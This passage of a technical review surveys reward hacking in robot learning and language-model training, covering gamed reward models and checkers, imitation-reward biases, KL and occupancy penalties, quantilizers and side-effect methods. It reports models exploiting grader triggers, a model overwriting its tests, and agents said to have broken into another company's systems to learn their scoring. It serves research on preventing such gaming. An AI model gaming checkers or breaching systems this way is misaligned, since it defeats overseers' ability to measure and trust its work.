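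The researchers then used the rule to make predictions before training. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed with stacking the right one. When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. The rule therefore predicted more wrong stacks only if the decoy was in that position.

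| Placement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, nearly red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Nearly red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, decoy either nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last placement, the target scored much higher than the blue decoy. The policy chose the same position for both decoys, and the target's position scored higher on average across the two. All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on the true result removed the wrong stacks, so the policy could learn the task there.

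The drawer result also held on a physical robot. The researchers ran the policies from simulation on a real cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two trained groups could be from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the other policies.

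### Removing credit for moving the wrong object

The repair in *CRITICHACK* removes the score a robot earns by moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put those objects back in their starting positions in the recorded states, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score them. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

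Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, again within the margin of error. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than a millimeter, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved more than a millimeter. Training with this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512 attempts.

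The repair requires a simulator that records where everything is, and it suits tasks in which the unnamed objects should stay where they are. If a robot had to move a cup to reach a plate, the new frames would show the cup back where it blocked the plate. The prediction rule is easier to apply because it needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to label the attempts that involve the wrong object, so the rule can detect only failures that the person knows to look for. Its predictions were right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training, but the studies covered only two tasks.

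### Mistakes that a language model can trigger

Training language models to do mathematics or programming also requires a success checker, such as an answer key, a set of tests or another model that grades the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors by such checkers. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model being trained can learn to trigger the mistake.

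Random mistakes mostly slow learning. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If 40% of verdicts are flipped in each direction, $J$ is 0.2, so right answers still have an advantage. In one experiment, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, $J$ is zero, and the model learned nothing. A positive $J$ doesn't guarantee learning, since a different model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped.

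Checker mistakes that the model can trigger are far more harmful. In controlled arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" left a model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

The harm depended on how often the model used the trigger initially and how much better those answers scored than its others. This is close to the rule from the drawer experiments, that an error spreads if the policy already makes it sometimes and it scores better than what it replaces. A judge that accepts a meaningless phrase can therefore do great damage once the model starts producing it. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

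Some consistent grading mistakes are nearly harmless because the model doesn't learn to exploit them. Weak programming tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the reward during training by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps.

The remedies resemble those for robots and have similar limits. Training a judge on phrases known to fool it cut wrongly accepted answers per training run from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judge between 9% and 31% of the time. In the arithmetic tasks where accuracy had stopped rising, using a trusted checker at every tenth step let the model keep improving, though more slowly than with a correct checker throughout. Preventing collapse required a trusted check every second step, and even then the model kept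 producing the trigger. Nearly all the studies that trained a model used Qwen models, so these results may not apply equally to other model families.

Gaming can go further if the model has access to the checker. One small model that could overwrite its tests ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of its programming problems. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

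### Copying a demonstrator's faults

A cloned policy doesn't search for loopholes, but it copies the flaws in its demonstrations. Luo and colleagues cloned their initial stacking policy from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy cube. In the placement where later training made results worse, the clone stacked the right cube in 24 of 128 attempts and the decoy in 26. It stacked both because its demonstrations showed both, so these errors don't count as gaming.

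Demonstrations can also include examples of gaming. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six language models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the tests. All six then practiced against a checker they could overwrite. Two began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that practiced without first copying such solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their true performance only stopped improving.

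These numbers are too small to show that copying makes cheating more likely, but they suggest that a rare fault in the demonstrations can become much more common once the model trains on a score that rewards it. Selecting the worked solutions by whether they solved the problem, rather than whether they passed the flawed checker, removed the copied cheating.

### Imitation with a score

GAIL rewards the learner for resembling the demonstrator, and the learner can game that reward. If the demonstrator always tilted the gripper slightly while picking up a cup, the discriminator could use the tilt to identify demonstrations. The learner could then earn reward by tilting its gripper without picking up the cup.

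This trick should not last, because the discriminator keeps training on the robot's new behavior and can learn that the cup never leaves the table. VICE relies on the same defense. If the demonstrations differ from the robot's attempts in something the robot can't change, such as the light in the room, the discriminator may use that to tell them apart instead. Its reward would then contain little information about how to behave.

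*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified a problem that further discriminator training does not fix. A common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a move came from the expert. This reward is never negative, and the learner gets nothing after the run ends, so it can collect more reward by prolonging the run.

The example has three states, which we can think of as a hall, a doorway and a room. The expert goes from the hall to the doorway and then into the room, where the run ends. The learner steps back from the doorway into the hall once before entering the room.

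| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Doorway back to hall | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Doorway to room | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 1.10 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the learner's loop earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives no reward for stepping back, but the learner is rewarded twice for approaching the doorway. Even if the learner began by copying the expert exactly, so that both of the expert's moves earned 0.69, adding the loop would raise its total from 1.38 to 2.05.

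Other rewards create different biases. The reward $\log D$ is never positive, so it encourages the learner to end the run as soon as possible, which is a problem if the task is to keep a robot upright. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained policy. Learners then often end their runs early instead of imitating the expert.

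A reward bias that happens to suit the task can make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated hopping robot an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move, so the robot got the same positive reward for each step it stayed up. Without using any demonstrations, it scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than a cloned policy's. The imitator that matched transitions in Yang and colleagues' hopping test scored about the same, so its score may also have come partly from the form of the reward.

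The solution is to treat the time after a run ends as a state with its own learned reward. The discriminator can then learn that the expert reaches this state and stays there, so finishing the task earns reward too. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. The arm failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations with the always-positive reward alone, but learned quickly when they added the correction. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argue in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that existing rewards also fail on tasks that can end in several states, and propose a new reward for those tasks.

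## Does keeping an agent close to demonstrated behavior stop it from gaming a target?

A common compromise uses both forms of example. The agent practices toward a target but loses reward for departing from a *base policy*, usually one cloned from demonstrations. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where $\tilde R$ is the *proxy reward*, the score that stands in for what the user wants, and $J$ is its average over the agent's discounted time. $D$ measures how far the agent's policy $\pi$ is from the base policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At $\beta=0$ the agent simply practices toward the target, and at a very large $\beta$ it stays with the base policy.

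Developers of language models usually let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' actions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for choosing a single response, which gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, as in the drawer experiments. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the score as the evidence.

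A response that the base policy never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score, but a rare response can become common. Suppose the base policy uses a loophole once in 10,000 attempts, and the loophole scores 1 while everything else scores 0.5. The agent then uses the loophole 1.5% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta=0.05$.

### Comparing actions or comparing states

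An *action penalty* compares the two policies' choices in each state the agent reaches, then averages the differences over the run. An *occupancy penalty* compares how the two policies divide their time among states, or among state-action pairs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the difference with a controller that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

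Suppose one controller alternates between giving 5% too little insulin and 5% too much, while another always gives 5% too little. A penalty on actions could be about the same for both, since every dose is off by the same amount. But only the second controller keeps pushing the patient's glucose in one direction, so a penalty on states would be larger for it.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no form of action penalty can guarantee an improvement over the base policy. For any such penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy raises the penalized score and lowers the true reward. In an analogous case, a robot works beside a vase that stays broken once it breaks. The proxy reward wrongly favors a broken vase, and at each step the learner is twice as likely as the base policy to knock the vase over.

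| Discount factor | Chance of breaking it per step, base and learner | Share of time broken, base and learner | Action divergence (KL) | State divergence ($\chi^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% and 2% | 50% and 66% | 0.0013 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 50% and 67% | 0.00013 | 0.11 |

As the effective length of the run grows, the action divergence shrinks toward zero while the harm stays the same. A long enough run therefore makes the action penalty too small to matter, whatever weight the user chose in advance.

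### A proxy that works for ordinary behavior

People usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a *correlated proxy* as one whose correlation with the true reward $R$ is positive over the states and actions of the base policy:

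$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. A learned reward model qualifies if it is accurate enough on that policy's behavior. If its mean squared error on that behavior is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least 0.8.

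The definition places no limit on how wrong the proxy can be in states that the base policy never reaches. Gaming here means that an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so an agent with mediocre results that still beats the base policy does not count.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi \parallel \rho_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

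The first term in the parentheses is the gain in proxy reward. The second is a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

$$\chi^2(\rho_\pi \parallel \rho_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\rho_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

Suppose $r=0.8$ and the agent has raised its proxy reward by 0.4 standard deviations. If the divergence is 0.25, the penalty is 0.3, and the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If the agent needed a divergence of 1 for the same gain, the penalty is 0.6, and the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations.

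The proof standardizes both rewards and considers the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy, that part has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. Changing the policy can raise its mean by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

The chi-squared divergence is especially sensitive to behavior that is rare under the base policy. Raising a state's share of time from 50% to 59% adds about 0.016 to the divergence, while raising it from 1% to 10% adds 0.81. KL divergence penalizes such increases less because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. When a state-action pair becomes 1,000 times as common, that logarithm is only 6.9.

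The theorem also suggests a weight for the penalty, $\beta = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, with $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as the measure of distance. An agent that maximizes the resulting objective exactly cannot do worse than the base policy, because staying with the base policy gives a bound of zero. But it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the bound positive. The bound also gives no guarantee for policies that reach states the base policy never visits, even if those states are improvements. And the user has to estimate $r$ without being able to measure the true reward.

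### The five tests

The researchers tested the idea in five environments, each with a known true reward that they used to evaluate the agents but not to train them.

| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | Short average commute | High average speed | Clone of a standard model of human driving |
| Setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic | Includes political costs | Omits the political cost of some decisions | Clone of real and hand-written strategies |
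| Giving insulin | Low risk to the patient's health | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Clone of an existing automatic controller |
| Answering as a chatbot | Score from a large reward model | Score from a much smaller one | Language model cloned from example answers |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Number of tomatoes watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

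The proxy correlated with the true reward under every base policy, but without a penalty, the agent gamed the proxy in every environment. In the traffic simulation, a car stopped permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the cars behind the stopped one remained stuck.

The next table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each entry is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight tested.

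| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, $\chi^2$ | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States only, $\chi^2$ | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, $\chi^2$ | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
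| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| States only, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The action and state-action penalties differ most clearly in glucose control. The action penalty prevented the collapse to −599.0, but it never produced a policy better than the base at any of the KL weights tried, which spanned a 20,000-fold range. The state-action penalty gained 25.0 of the 29.2 points available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best occupancy penalty stopped the gaming but gained only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

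Occupancy penalties did not show their usual advantage in traffic control. The states-only $\chi^2$ penalty scored −2.18, well below the action penalty's −1.29 and barely above the base policy. At the next weaker weight tested, the median was −42.24, so no tested weight both stopped the gaming and allowed much improvement. The states-only KL penalty had a good median, but its results varied so much between runs that at least one must have gone badly wrong.

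The table is also more favorable than what a user could expect, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight. A weight that was too low or too high could hurt the score. In traffic control, the state-action $\chi^2$ penalty scored −1.15 at its best weight and −54.35 at a quarter of that weight. For glucose, five times the best weight lowered the score to −113.3, worse than the base policy, which shouldn't happen if training maximized the objective exactly.

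Part of the reason may be that an occupancy penalty is harder to apply. An action penalty needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions, while an occupancy penalty needs runs from both policies and a discriminator like GAIL's to estimate how their occupancies differ.

### Why the two penalties coincide for a single-turn chatbot

A single-turn chatbot receives a prompt, gives one response, and the run ends. Its policy has no influence on which prompts arrive, so its occupancy is

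$$\rho_\pi(\text{prompt},\text{response}) = p(\text{prompt})\,\pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the same for the base policy, so it cancels in the comparison. Comparing occupancies is then the same as comparing actions, so the chatbot column has no separate occupancy results. The choice of divergence still mattered. With the KL penalty, one of the five runs gamed the proxy and won only 12% of comparisons with the base policy, while all five runs with the $\chi^2$ penalty won between 52% and 54%.

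The two KL penalties also agree if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a separate action, provided that the action penalty adds up the differences instead of averaging them. The state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Matching states and matching actions are again equivalent because the state records the history.

Random replies from a user or a tool don't make the two penalties differ, as long as the state contains the whole transcript. Both policies face the same reply probabilities, so these cancel, as the prompt probabilities do. The penalties differ when the state instead describes the world, such as the files on a computer, because many sequences of commands can leave the same files. For example, an agent might delete a folder with one command or delete its files one at a time. An action penalty could treat these very differently, while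 a penalty on the files alone would depend mainly on how often the base policy leaves the folder deleted. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to diverge as developers trained language models for longer conversations and tool use.

### When no penalty weight works

Even an occupancy penalty needs a weight strong enough to rule out gaming and weak enough to allow real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether such a weight exists in four gridworlds. For each gridworld, they trained three policies: a safe policy in a version without the loophole, a gaming policy on the proxy reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any weight would give the good policy the highest penalized score when the penalty measured distance from the safe policy.

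Let $J_S$, $J_G$ and $J_T$ be the proxy rewards of the safe, gaming and good policies, and let $D_G$ and $D_T$ be the distances of the last two from the safe policy. If the gaming policy is further away than the good one, the weight must satisfy

$$\frac{J_G-J_T}{D_G-D_T} < \beta < \frac{J_T-J_S}{D_T}$$

Suppose an agent's reward is reduced by a weight times its distance from demonstrated behavior. The safe policy has a reward of 10 at a distance of 0, the good policy has 14 at a distance of 2, and the gaming policy has 30 at a distance of 6. The good policy scores higher than the gaming policy only if the weight is above 4, and higher than the safe policy only if the weight is below 2, so no weight works. If the gaming policy's reward were only 18, any weight between 1 and 2 would work.

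The researchers repeated the test with ten training runs per gridworld and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one weight worked.

| Randomness and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor actions by estimated value, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Favor actions by estimated value, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
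| 5% random actions, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No weight worked in Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent can flip a switch that makes each rock worth 10, while a diamond is worth 1. Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, is a partial exception.

This is limited evidence against relying on the penalty. Opryshko and colleagues ranked ready-made policies rather than training any with the penalty. Training might have found a policy that improved on the safe one without matching the good one. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with the penalty on their own tomato grid, and it worked very well. Their base policy had learned from the true reward and only needed to lose its random actions, so a much better policy was close by. The safe policies in Opryshko and colleagues' study had no exposure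 to the full environment. A penalty is most useful when good behavior lies near the base policy and the loophole does not yield too much reward.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a base policy. When the agent gets an unexpected reward, it trains one temporary copy of itself with that experience and another without it. It keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second under the agent's current estimate of reward. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. But the agent needs initial data free of gaming, and on the tomato grid it also needed a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the loophole.

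### When the base policy is a prediction

A cloned base policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent may stay close to this prediction without behaving as the person would.

A KL penalty toward a cloned base policy can fail to keep an agent close to the person who was cloned, partly because KL divergence is asymmetric. Cloning makes $D(\text{person} \parallel \text{base})$ small, so the base policy gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does. The penalty makes $D(\text{agent} \parallel \text{base})$ small. Keeping both small does not limit $D(\text{agent} \parallel \text{person})$. Suppose the person never takes some action and the base policy gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has no penalty, but $D(\text{agent}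 \parallel \text{person})$ is infinite.

The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful predictor can't rule out much. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable rule for the person's behavior, with more weight on rules that have shorter programs. The rules "act like this person" and "act like this person until a certain event, then maximize reward" fit the demonstrations equally well if the event has never happened.

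If the second rule takes 20 more bits to write down, its weight is still about a millionth of the first one's. An agent that follows it after the event can therefore diverge by at most 20 bits in total, or about 14 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms), however long it goes on maximizing reward. More demonstrations help very little, because some simple event will always be new. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

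No real system is an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral played the student and served as the teacher's base policy. The researchers capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student then sent empty replies too. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. Once the transcript showed this pattern, the base policy also predicted more empty replies, so each further one added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

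A cap of 10 nats on divergence from the base policy lets an agent always do something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that share of real conversations. Another language model preferred the base policy's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the cap, the silences were at least as frequent, so a small average divergence per token can still allow a large change in behavior.

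Comparing states instead of actions wouldn't help here, because the state is the whole transcript. A $\chi^2$ penalty would be much stricter, since a KL divergence of 10 nats implies a $\chi^2$ divergence of at least 22,000, but it would still measure distance from the predictor, not from the person. The experiment shows an agent steering a predictor into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, but it doesn't confirm the theory's claim that the most rewarding behavior is generally simple.

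The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the base policy uses 70% and 10% and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the plausible models include the correct one, an agent is at least as close to the person as it is to this base policy. The requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy efficiently for a large model, and it would also limit how far the agent could surpass people.

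### Choosing from the top of the demonstrated range

A *quantilizer* directly limits how much more common any behavior can become than it is under the base policy. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by how likely the base policy was to take it.

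Suppose a person asked to free up disk space deletes something important once in 1,000 attempts. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ discards the lowest-scoring 90% of what the person might do and makes the rest ten times as likely. It therefore deletes something important at most once in 100 attempts, even if every such deletion scores well. With $q=0.01$, the limit is one in ten. Expected harm of any kind is also at most $1/q$ times the person's, and the user doesn't need to know which deletions are harmful. At $q=0.1$, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the person's behavior is only 2.3 nats.

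The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes many choices. If it quantilizes each of five steps separately with $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become $10^5$ times as likely as it was under the demonstrated behavior. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, under an assumption about how costs can depend on one another.

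The guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's mistakes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best worst-case result if the proxy can overestimate performance by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can be far off in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested a simple quantilizer that ranks human demonstrations by the proxy and imitates the best ones. In three simulated tasks, an agent trained only on the proxy gamed it. For example, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat that agent on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only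 task where the guarantee applied. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 1% was about four games.

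## How does each form handle side effects?

A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not require and the specification does not mention, such as breaking the vase on the grid. In this example, the robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its target, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Target | Short route, vase broken | Detour, vase whole |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on the top middle square | 0.81 | 0.66 |
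| Robot on the top middle square and vase whole | 0 | 0.66 |

Discounting favors the short route when the target specifies only position, and removing the discount would only make the two routes tie. Adding an intact vase to the target protects the vase, and this one extra condition is enough because the grid contains only one fragile object. A target for a real room would need a condition for everything in the room that a robot could damage.

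### The frame problem

Logicians met a similar difficulty when they tried to describe actions. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, first posed the *frame problem*, which *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) defines as "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of painting a red object blue and then moving it to the garden. From the rules "painting changes the color" and "moving changes the position", a program cannot conclude that the object in the garden is blue, because the rules allow that moving it changed its color. Someone has to add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to nearly 100,000 rules.

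The usual solution is to assume that properties stay the same unless there is evidence otherwise, and logicians now have workable versions of this assumption. But it only helps predict what will happen, so a robot can know that driving over the center square will break the vase without knowing whether anyone minds. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that rewards also leave this out, since people specify the task and forget to say what the robot should not do.

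A similar default for goals would be to change only what the task requires. This is hard to make precise because a robot that fetches a cup also has to move the spoon in it, and people keep changing the room while the robot works.

### Targets that fix the whole state

The simplest way to include everything in the target is to use a full photograph of the room. Suppose the photograph shows a cup on the table, a closed window and a sandwich on a plate. Before the robot finishes, someone opens the window and eats the sandwich. A robot that tries to match the photograph closes the window, but it cannot restore the sandwich. If it is rewarded only for an exact match, every action now earns the same reward, so it has no reason even to move the cup to the table.

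Both problems have appeared in experiments with penalties for departing from the starting state. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, a toy train runs around a track while the robot goes to a door. A robot that lost reward for every difference from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a sushi restaurant environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Some agents that compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt to stop anyone from eating it. Another agent was penalized whenever it could no longer return to the exact starting state. Returning was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was constant and had no effect on its behavior.

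A good target therefore has to include the vase and leave out the window. Several success examples from different days can help, because the window will be open in some and closed in others. But they will not distinguish the vase from things that just happen to stay the same, such as a box that nobody has moved yet.

### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstrator who steers around a vase doesn't have to mention it, or even think of it as part of the task. A robot that copies the route also avoids the vase, along with any other object the demonstrator steered around out of habit.

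The protection covers only places where the demonstrator had a choice. Suppose a glass lamp stands on the bottom right square. The left detour looks the same whether or not the demonstrator cares about the lamp. A cloned policy will avoid the lamp as long as it stays on the demonstrated route. A robot that matches only the demonstrator's time at the goal and on the vase's square can do so by either detour, so it may go right and break the lamp.

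Since a cloned policy also copies its demonstrator's faults, it will scratch the floor if the demonstrator always did.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A robot may have no demonstration near the lamp, but it can still see that the lamp is intact. Shah and colleagues use this kind of observation as evidence of what people want. People have usually been acting in a room for some time before a robot arrives, so the room's current state partly reflects their preferences. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been avoiding it.

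Their method treats the present state $s_0$ as the end of a demonstration that nobody recorded. It assumes that a person, whom they call Alice, has been acting for some number of steps with unknown reward weights $\theta$. The probability of the present state is a sum over everything she could have done:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) assumes that Alice is noisily rational, as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and searches for the reward weights that make $s_0$ most probable. For each possible past, it computes how the weights would change if that past had been recorded as a demonstration, then averages these changes according to how likely each past is.

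Suppose a robot knows only that someone crossed the vase grid once and that the vase is still intact. The vase had a 15% chance of surviving if the person cared only about the number of steps, and a 90% chance if they also had a penalty of 4 for entering its square. Its survival therefore multiplies the odds that the person has this penalty by about 6.2, as much as seeing the left detour did. If the vase survived ten crossings and the person chose a route independently each time, the factor is about 80 million. The ten crossings provide much less evidence if the person goes left out of habit.

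The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one it was given, with a weight $\lambda$ that balances the two. Shah and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds against three other agents. One used only the given reward, one was also penalized for changing the scene's initial features, and one used relative reachability, a penalty for making states unreachable.

| Environment | Instruction alone | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
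|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction includes the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

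In the room with a vase, the agent was told to go to a purple door, and the shortest path went through the vase. RLSP inferred that Alice disliked broken vases. It also inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because most of the routes she could have taken crossed one. In the room with a train, it avoided both the vase and the train but put no weight on the train's position, because that position didn't help explain Alice's actions.

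The apple and battery tests are harder because the right behavior changes the room. In the first, the robot had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and went on picking them. In the second, a train needed a new battery every ten steps, and one of the room's two batteries was already gone. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted either the train to run or fewer batteries. It could hardly tell these goals apart, but both led it to put the other battery in the train, which the two penalties counted as damage.

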